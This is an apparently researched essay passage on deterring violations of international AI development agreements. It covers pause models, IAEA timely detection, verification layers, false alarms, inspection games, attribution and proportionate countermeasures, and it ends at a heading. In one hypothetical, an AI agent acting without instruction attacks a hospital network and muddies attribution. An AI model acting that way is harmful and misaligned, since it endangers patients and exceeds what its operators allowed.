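Even lax monitoring costs money, and a government will not join an agreement that costs more to police than it is worth. Pausing together instead of racing is worth 1.5 to each country. In the baseline, a rate of 0.032 findings a month costs each of them 0.86, more than half of that benefit. Neither would pay for a rate above 0.056, so the agreement can hold only if a rate no higher than that is enough to deter cheating.

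Restarting after a finding must also be worthwhile. A country that restarts recovers its half of strategic control, worth 2, if the race does not end in catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also lowers the country's payoff by 0.6 through extra development and by 0.2 through a 20-percentage-point rise in the risk to its survival. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

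That comparison depends on how dangerous a race looks. Gan also ran the model with risks based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed 36-month pause 2.3% of the time. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But avoiding a race is worth so little that, at the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation fails almost at once. The agreement is most likely to hold when governments see a race as dangerous enough to avoid but survivable enough to threaten.

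### A window that shrinks

Both countries can keep buying chips during a pause on capability. In Gan's baseline, computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to computing power, a country's research capacity doubles only once a year, but it does so while neither country's models improve. A follower that starts cheating in the second year of the pause therefore starts from the same capability as it would have in the first year, but advances faster.

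| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The break-even point comes at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. An observer who compared the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout and no sign that the agreement was about to fail. Month 18.9 is less than a third of the way through a five-year pause like Plan A's.

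The date moves a good deal with the cost of monitoring and with the time it takes to restart after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never holds | never holds | never holds |

The model extends only to month 31.8 because Gan's pause ends after 36 months, and a later cheater would not catch up before the scheduled restart. At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement's life by about four months, because the agreement then needs one more month of window and the window shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month around that time. A government could gain a lot by preparing its restart in advance.

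Gan finds that the agreement also lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both, which leaves more to spend on monitoring and less reason to cheat. But if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

A limit on chips would therefore help an agreement on capability last. In the model, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a cap that froze the follower's computing power would hold its catch-up time steady. Abecassis argued for capping chips because an enforcer can easily count them. In Gan's model, a cap also preserves the time to respond, which a promise not to automate research does not.

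### Where the result is fragile

At 32%, a calculating government is indifferent between cheating and complying. If it cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or values the prize more than Gan assumes, it succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the highest rate they would accept. Even at that highest rate, about half of attempts would succeed. Monitoring good enough to deter cheating may therefore do little to protect a country if deterrence fails.

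The model also does not predict that the two countries will cooperate, because racing remains an equilibrium even after they sign the agreement and pay for the monitoring. If each country expects the other to cheat, its best response is to cheat too, since a country that waits while its rival advances can at best restart late. An agreement that meets Gan's condition could hold, but only if both countries expect it to.

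The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan writes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. A modest change, such as making an unanswered breakout worth 4.0 instead of 3.2 with everything else the same, is enough to reverse the result, because the monitoring needed to deter it would already cost too much on the first day. The cost of monitoring is also invented, and it covers only resources, not the secrets a country gives up when it opens its data centers to inspectors.

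In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in means of proving what they have been used for, Aarne and Petrie (2025) built a simpler model that is just as sensitive to its assumptions. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1, of winning a race at 1.5, and of losing it at 0, and they assume a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both. Cheating first is worthwhile only if it gives a country more than a 74% chance of winning. Faster detection brings the cheater's chance closer to 50%, so quick detection keeps the agreement stable. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%, and detection has to be almost immediate. Above about 2.2, even instant detection fails, because a 50% chance of winning is already worth more than restraint. Aarne and Petrie think that governments that valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount would value winning at between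 2 and 10. They chose 1.5 because states may care mostly about keeping what they have, and their favorable result depends on that judgment.

Other writers think governments have much less reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They reason that an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to provoke a rival into attacking first, escape its makers' control, or give whoever runs it unchecked power at home. In a trust dilemma, *G* is zero or negative, so deterrence requires no detection. Monitoring still helps by reassuring each side that the other is not racing.

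Gan assumes a 20% chance that a lone secret advance ends in catastrophe. If governments put that chance above 34%, an unanswered breakout would be worth less to them than a mutual pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Governments may well disagree about this figure, or revise it when a new leader takes office. An agreement that has to survive such changes needs monitoring strong enough for the prisoner's dilemma.

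Rivals that are closer to each other have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power, relying on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at the baseline cost, though one could start at half that cost and hold briefly. If the two countries are equal in both capability and computing power, either one gets ahead as soon as it cheats. The agreement then never holds if a six-month lead is decisive, but it holds until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive.

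Gan's main result counts the follower's breakout as successful once it overtakes the paused leader. In the baseline, however, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because it has far more computing power. The breakout is dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little to gain from cheating, and the agreement has to restrain the leader instead. The leader's response window in the baseline is an assumption.

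Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both governments see it. A real finding might be a satellite image or a source's report, which the accused government would deny. Arguing over it would use up part of the response window.

### Timely detection in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have worked with something like a response window for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary describes this work as deterring states "through the risk of early detection". To decide what counts as early, the IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state might be able to make a bomb with, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon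 parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set a detection goal for each kind of material to go with these estimates.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
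| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency now also sets targets for individual countries, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

The IAEA's detection goals for the most dangerous materials were too slow even if inspectors met them. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the nuclear physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) found the estimate of 7 to 10 days for making weapon parts reasonable, since Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A detection goal of one month therefore allows a state to finish its weapon parts before anyone notices. Cochran added that inspections were less frequent than the goals required. He also thought that even a one-month goal left too little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff have to report to its board,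 and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone can apply pressure.

Delay would also weaken an AI agreement that relied on sanctions. Each week a coalition spends agreeing on a response leaves less time for that response to work, and in Gan's baseline even a two-month delay ends the agreement at month 10.9. The response Gan models is quicker because a government can restart its own program without anyone's permission.

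The nuclear rules also save time by not requiring inspectors to find out whether missing plutonium is going into a bomb. An article in the IAEA Bulletin explains that this is because the model agreement for inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers material that a state has diverted "for purposes unknown". An AI agreement could similarly treat a large number of unaccounted-for chips as a violation, whatever they are computing. The parties would first need an agreed register of chips, like the accounts of nuclear material that inspectors use. Inspectors also look for salami tactics, in which a state takes a little material at a time until it has a significant quantity.

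The IAEA's 2001 figures for detection probability show how much deterrence depends on what happens after a finding. In planning how much material to sample, inspectors aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they wanted high assurance and 20% where low assurance was enough, with false alarms at 5% or less. By the formula for a timely response, a 90% chance deters even if the state's loss from the response is only a ninth of what it would gain. A 20% chance deters only if the loss is four times the gain. Inspectors do not control the size of that loss. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s calls deterrence a subsidiary purpose of inspections and says it depends on early detection and the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow. According to the booklet, inspections are valuable chiefly as evidence that a country is keeping its word, which is also what monitoring would supply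 in a trust dilemma.

A nuclear detection standard does not carry over directly to AI. Nuclear conversion times have changed little (the agency published the same estimates in 2001 and 2022), while the corresponding time in Gan's model falls by more than half in two years. An inspectorate that could detect secret AI development within ten months would be in time at the start of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later the follower would need only 8.6 months, so an inspectorate that took the full ten months would report the violation after the follower had overtaken the leader. Gan therefore suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, or a pause that ends earlier.

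## Missed violations, false alarms and uncertain attribution

In Gan's model, every finding is true and identifies the violator. Real monitoring misses some violations, flags some actors who complied, and sometimes attributes a violation to the wrong actor. These errors affect both the enforcer's chance of noticing a violation and its willingness to respond, and some ways of reducing them weaken deterrence.

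### What monitoring of AI can and cannot see

Monitoring works best on things that are large, few and slow to build. Advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain, and a data center that holds thousands of them is a large industrial site that needs a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers. If governments let inspectors in, the inspectors could immediately start visiting known sites, counting chips and installing cameras.

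Inspectors who know where the chips are can check what a lab says it used them for. They could rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and see whether the declared work takes up nearly all of the chips' time. If it does, too little capacity is left for a forbidden training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that a declared model came from the declared training, that the model has the properties the rules require, that declared work accounts for all use of the known data centers, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. Six largely independent layers of evidence could serve these tasks: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs,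 interviews with staff, and espionage. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone, so the regime could survive the failure of one. But the tasks do not back each other up, so a regime is about as strong as its performance on the task it does worst, however many layers it has. For example, perfect checks on declared training runs are little use if the verifier cannot rule out a hidden stock of chips.

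Most of these tools do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but experts disagree about how well they work. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

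Better algorithms change what chips can do but don't show up in a count of chips. The six layers cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so they would miss small projects. Even when inspectors find a cluster of chips, they have to judge what it was used to produce. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) contrasts this with chemical weapons inspections, where finding sarin is enough to establish a violation because sarin has no civilian use. The paper also notes that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

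An enforcer can therefore hope for a fairly high chance of detecting violations of a cap on chips or on very large training runs. It should expect a lower chance for a limit on automated research, and a very low one for most red lines on how AI is used, unless an insider reports the violation.

### Why states accept less monitoring than they could have

Governments often refuse monitoring that would deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is weakly defended. If they learn too much, the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. The two states can agree on inspections only if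 some level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating without revealing that much.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling, and the model's two states would always reach an agreement, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would be no better off than without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race by complying.

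Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They did not limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and only intrusive inspections could have revealed the switch. Britain opposed such inspections partly because it did not want other countries to know that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

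Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted a test ban to include inspections of suspicious sites. The negotiations became a dispute over how many inspections to allow. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States suggested 20, and that in November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the idea, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev reopened the question in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962 but would allow at most two or three. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven.

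An article in War on the Rocks argues that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the Western negotiators replied that they would accept a ban on tests in three environments, without inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that had required inspectors.

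AI agreements may likewise limit only what governments can count from outside. According to the War on the Rocks article, a monitor of training runs might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Better AI would help a monitor detect violations, but it would also help it learn more from the same records, including old ones it had stored.

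The superpowers found a way around this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but realized that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own plants on those terms. It then devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything technical about the others. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched what left the gate. An AI equivalent would be a chip that can prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing anything else about it. The War on the Rocks article calls it a conjecture that such filtering would hold up against a state.

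In Gan's model, the floor more than doubles during the first two years of a pause, so two governments that start with inspections both tolerate could later need inspections that one of them refuses.

### False alarms and the will to respond

Refusing inspections can itself look like a violation. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman explain that the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, a misreading that contributed to the 2003 invasion. Baker and colleagues note that enforcers of AI rules could likewise presume that an actor who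 refuses to cooperate is in violation. This would save time, but the presumption would also fall on governments that refuse in order to protect other secrets.

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agreement covers 100 data centers and one is in violation. A test flags a violator 90% of the time and a compliant site 5% of the time, a false alarm rate that nuclear inspectors treated as acceptable. On average, it flags 0.9 violators and 4.95 compliant sites (5% of 99). A flagged site therefore has about a 15% chance (0.9/5.85) of being the violator.

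If the enforcer responded to every flag, these false alarms would barely weaken deterrence. Violating would still raise the actor's chance of a response from 5% to 90%, compared with 0% to 90% without false alarms. But the enforcer would act against five or six innocent sites for every guilty one. It might accept that if the response were a request for documents, but not if it were sabotage or the loss of a license. If the actor knows the enforcer will hold back for this reason, the 90% detection rate won't deter it.

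A second check on the flagged sites helps a great deal if it is independent of the first and equally accurate.

| Violators among 100 sites | Chance that a flagged site is guilty | Chance after a second check also flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 77% |
| 5 | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 82% | 99% |

The second check also clears some violators. Both checks flag only 81% of violators, less than the 83% needed to deter an actor with a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 200, even when the response is in time. The second check takes up part of the response window too. A strange but legal project that set off the first alarm will probably set off the second, unless the second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as interviews instead of power readings.

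The table also shows that alarms become less convincing as deterrence improves. With 20 violators among 100 sites, an enforcer can be fairly sure that a flagged site is in violation. Once deterrence has cut the number of violators to one, a flag is probably a mistake, and the enforcer has more reason to ignore it.

At 15%, an alarm justifies an inspection but hardly a penalty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing automatically trigger inspections. They write that under past treaties, states have not called for a special inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. With automatic triggers, no one would have to make the accusation, but someone would still have to act on what inspectors found.

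### Inspecting an actor who expects it

An inspector with a limited budget has to choose when to inspect, and the actor takes this into account when choosing when to violate. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler developed it for arms control in the 1960s, according to Ferguson and Melolidakis in *On the Inspection Game*. One application Dresher had in mind in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) was choosing which seismic events to inspect under a test ban.

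In the game von Stengel (2014) describes, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. In a two-month example, the inspector has one inspection and the actor can see whether it has been used. The actor gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first month, the actor can safely violate in the second. If the inspector always saves it, the actor violates in the first. The inspector does best by inspecting in the first month with probability 1/3. The actor then expects to gain 1/3 whether it violates at once (2/3 − 1/3) or waits and violates only if the inspection has been used (1/3 × 1).

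A yearly quota like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over has the same weakness. After the inspector has used the last inspection, nothing deters a violation until the next year.

The best-known version of the game has no quota. Instead, each inspection costs the inspector *C*, and catching a violation brings a reward *R* that is larger than *C*. *G* and *L* are the actor's gain and loss, as before. If the inspector always inspected, nobody would violate and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never did, everyone would violate. The game therefore settles only where both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with no preference:

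- The inspector inspects with probability *G*/*L*, since at that rate violating and complying are worth the same to the actor.
- The actor violates with probability *C*/*R*, since at that rate inspecting and staying home are worth the same to the inspector.

The first ratio is the detection probability from the last section that deters a violation when the response comes too late to take back the gain. The second is more surprising because it does not depend on the penalty. In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to argue that harsher penalties do not reduce crime. If a government doubles the fine for a forbidden AI use, fewer companies break the rule at first. The regulator then finds fewer violations per inspection and inspects less, until breaking the rule is as attractive as before. A lasting reduction would require cheaper inspections or larger rewards to the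 regulator for catching violators.

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment in Leipzig, described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009). The 196 participants earned money in a quiz and then became either inspectees, who could steal from each other, or inspectors. They played 30 rounds in groups that changed every round. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and catching a thief earned 10. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between sessions.

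| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted theft rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted inspection rate | 83% | 20% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty was high, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Rauhut estimated in 2006 slides that the higher penalty lowered theft by about 21 percentage points and inspection by about 15. Rauhut (2009) added in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, the paper on the same experiment, that people learn only slowly in this game. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

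A later experiment with 200 people, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), raised the inspectors' rewards instead. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, which it does not predict. Both experiments suggest that an enforcer can expect some benefit from higher penalties and some from cheaper or better rewarded inspections. How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Students playing for small sums had 15 rounds to adjust to unprofitable inspections, while a finance ministry may have years to notice that an AI inspectorate never finds anything and cut its budget.

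An inspector can avoid the problem by committing to an inspection rate before the actor decides. If a thief gains 5 and the penalty is 25, committing to inspect 21% of the time deters a rational thief, because the expected penalty is 5.25. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that in games like Dresher's, the inspector can announce the same random schedule it would have used anyway, and the actor will comply as long as inspections remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms.

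The leader has to keep paying for inspections that find nothing. No inspector in Rauhut's experiment would have volunteered to do this, since theft did not harm the inspectors. The commitment has to come from those harmed by violations, such as a legislature that sets the number of AI audits by law or governments that set it by treaty.

### When several suspects could have done it

An enforcer may know that someone crossed a line without knowing who. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models an enforcer that faces several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it does so if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The enforcer then sees evidence that may suggest an attack when there was none, fail to reveal a real one, or point to the wrong attacker.

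The enforcer gains something by retaliating, but hitting an innocent party does it greater harm. It therefore retaliates only when it is sure enough that its target is guilty. If the gain is a quarter as large as the harm, the enforcer has to be more than 75% sure.

When attribution is uncertain, one state's attacks can encourage another's. Suppose two states are equally likely to be behind any attack and the evidence does not favor either, so each has a 50% chance of being responsible. If one doubles its attacks, the chance that it was behind any given attack rises to 67%, and the other's falls to 33%. The other state now has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more as well. This spiral has a limit because suspicion depends on each state's share of the attacks, and if both double their attacks, each share returns to 50%.

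Russia seems to have taken advantage of this at the 2018 Winter Olympics. American officials said that its military intelligence agency disguised a cyberattack on the opening ceremony as the work of North Korea, which was already a prime suspect because of its earlier hacks. Baliga and colleagues therefore object to the 2018 US cyber strategy's focus on China and Russia. If the United States focuses less on other countries, they attack more, which makes China and Russia less suspect.

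Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the enforcer can tell who launched the additional ones or can attribute them as easily as the rest. But missing an attack can be better than detecting it without being able to tell who launched it, because the unattributed attack casts doubt on evidence against others.

In one example with invented numbers, better detection backfires. Iran is the enforcer, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, correctly identifies a third and mistakes a third for Israeli ones. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing but mistakes them for Saudi ones, so it can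 be less sure who is behind an attack that looks Saudi.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Israel is guilty when the evidence points to Israel | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty when the evidence points to it | 100% | 50% |
| Share of opportunities Israel uses to attack | 80% | 100% |
| Share of opportunities Saudi Arabia uses to attack | 50% | 100% |
| Iran retaliates | against either | never |

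Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating when the evidence points there. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look like Israel's, so Iran can no longer trust evidence against Israel either. Although Iran misses fewer attacks than before, it doesn't deter any.

Refining evidence that is already good enough to act on can also backfire. In another example, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then learns to recognize code that only North Korea uses, which appears in a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When the code is missing, the United States suspects a false alarm and retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea then attacks at 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%. Deterrence weakens in these examples because attackers know how good the enforcer's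 evidence is and adjust to it.

In the model, an enforcer can deter more attacks by committing beforehand to how it will respond. It should promise to respond to strong evidence more often than it will later want to, just as an inspector who commits first has to keep inspecting. But it should sometimes respond to weak evidence less often than it will want to, because a growing share of weak signals are false alarms as the strong threat deters real attacks. Some American writers have proposed holding a government responsible for any cyberattack launched from its territory. Baliga and colleagues consider location alone to be weak evidence that can lead to retaliation against the wrong party.

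In the model, giving the enforcer a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an enforcer that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. Adding a harsher weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model, but the model leaves out some of the dangers of harsh weapons, such as the risk that using nuclear weapons first would come to seem normal. It also assumes that an enforcer that is certain of the culprit wants to retaliate, but real enforcers often don't.

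Suppose an agreement bans AI systems from carrying out cyberattacks on their own, and an AI agent shuts down part of a country's hospital network. The attack could have come from State A, State B, or a company's agent that nobody told to attack. Each source is behind one such attack a year, and the evidence points to the true source 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time. The enforcer responds if it is at least 55% sure of the source. When the evidence points to either state, that state is responsible 60% of the time, so the enforcer responds.

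Then company agents become more common, and stray attacks rise to three a year. Evidence now points to State A 0.6 times a year after its own attacks, 0.2 times after State B's and 0.6 times after stray ones, so State A is responsible in only 43% of these cases. The enforcer stops responding to either state, though neither has changed its behavior. If both states step up their attacks together, each can launch about two a year before the evidence against it is convincing again. Stray agents therefore have the same effect as an additional aggressive attacker, except that threats of retaliation can't deter them.

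Telling stray agents apart from state ones would help more than detecting more attacks without learning where they came from, which would not solve this problem. If companies logged what their agents did and reported break-ins promptly, so that only 5% of stray attacks pointed to each state, State A would be guilty in 63% of the cases that pointed to it, and the enforcer would respond again. Governments could pass on such reports through the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026. But a state that had ordered an attack could use the same channel to blame a stray agent, so the reports would be convincing only if the other side could check the logs.

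## How large and how long a proportionate response should be

An enforcer that is sure enough who committed a violation still has to choose a response. Actors can choose how serious a violation to commit, and some of the actors an enforcer punishes are innocent. The deterrence formulas favor the harshest response available because they assume a guilty actor with only one possible violation, and for that actor a larger penalty never deters less than a smaller one.

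### Leaving the violator something to lose

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), George Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Such a punishment lacks what economists call marginal deterrence, the extra reason that a heavier penalty for a worse offense gives an offender not to commit it. Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* traces the idea to the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria in the 18th century, and More had made a similar point before that.

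A made-up example shows the benefits and drawbacks of graded penalties. Two labs can each commit a small violation, such as training one model slightly above a computing limit, or a large one, such as secretly automating their research. The enforcer responds to violations half the time, too late to take back the gain, and can impose a loss of at most 200.

| | Penalty of 200 for either violation | Penalty of 100 for the small one, 200 for the large one |
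|---|---|---|
| Lab A (gains 60 from the small violation, 95 from the large one) | complies | commits the small violation |
| Lab B (gains 120 from the small violation, 160 from the large one) | commits the large violation | commits the small violation |

With a flat penalty, Lab B expects to lose 100 whichever violation it commits, so it chooses the one with the larger gain. The graded scale makes the small violation the better choice for Lab B, but it also tempts Lab A, which would otherwise have complied, to commit a small violation. The enforcer should accept this trade-off if the large violation is much more dangerous than two small ones.

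The enforcer faces this choice only because its response is limited. If it could impose a loss of 250 for the small violation and 400 for the large one, both labs would comply. An enforcer that can impose only limited losses therefore has to reserve its largest penalties for the worst violations. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that the penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. In an AI agreement, an enforcer might leave small overruns of a chip limit unpunished.

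A larger penalty is not the only deterrent to large violations, because a state also pursues serious offenders more tenaciously, as Stigler noted. Large AI violations also tend to take more chips and more people, which makes them easier to notice. But an actor that splits its gain into many small violations risks detection each time. If the enforcer has an independent 20% chance of noticing each violation, a lab that commits five has a 67% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 20% for a lab that commits a single large one. Stigler thought this gave offenders a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums, and equal penalties for large and small violations would strengthen that incentive.

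Grading the response also gives a lab that has already crossed a line a reason to stop, because going further would bring a larger response if the enforcer catches it. A lab that expects the maximum response however far it goes has no such reason.

### What the law of countermeasures allows

International law has its own reasons for keeping responses proportionate. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on how a state may respond when another state breaks an obligation to it. The injured state may withhold something it owes the other state, for example by freezing that state's assets. The articles call this a countermeasure.

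Many of the responses open to an enforcer of AI red lines are retorsion rather than countermeasures. The commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, describes retorsion as unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as an embargo or the end of voluntary aid. If no agreement obliges the United States to sell China advanced chips, it can stop selling them for any reason, and the articles do not require the response to be proportionate. Retorsion is also the only option when the violator has broken no legal obligation, which may well be the case for a violation of the Trump-Xi understanding.

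A state may take countermeasures only if another state has committed a wrongful act against it. It must first demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate. It may not use force or breach its obligations to third states, and the measures should be reversible as far as possible. They must end once the other state has stopped the violation and made up for the injury, because their purpose is to restore compliance, not to punish. A state that misjudges whether a violation took place "acts at its peril", according to the commentary, and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. A state that took countermeasures over the flagged data center in the earlier example, when it was only 15% certain of a violation, would be taking a large legal risk.

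The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the act was and which rights are at stake. Two cases show how loosely courts have measured this:

- France refused to let the American airline Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on its flights from the US west coast. The United States answered by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted this, although it hurt the French side more, because the tribunal also counted the importance of the principle to American air transport policy.
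- Hungary abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, which then diverted the river on its own. In 1997 the International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty, but ruled the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

Neither court asked what it would have taken to deter the violation. Suppose a violation brings the violator 100 and injures the other state by 100, and the injured state notices only half of such violations, always too late to undo them. To be deterred, the violator must expect to lose 200 each time it is caught, but a response scaled to the injury would come to about 100. The response can be larger if the violated principle is important, but nobody can say beforehand how much larger. And because countermeasures end when the violator complies, an actor that complies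 as soon as it is caught may lose little beyond the reparation it owes.

Under international law, countermeasures are more likely to count as proportionate if they concern the same obligation that the other side broke or a closely related one. A government that restarts its own AI program because its rival has secretly resumed, as in Gan's model, fits this well because it suspends the same obligation its rival broke. Responses that hit the rival's companies are legally riskier. In 2007 a tribunal rejected a tax that Mexico had defended as a response to American breaches of their trade agreement, because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States without impairing the protections it owed to foreign investors.

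Governments can also set their own rules by treaty, because the articles apply only where a treaty does not provide different ones. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, may retaliate against each other only through its dispute procedure. An AI treaty could set penalties larger than the injury to make up for undetected violations, and each member would have accepted them in advance.

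### A draft treaty that allows force

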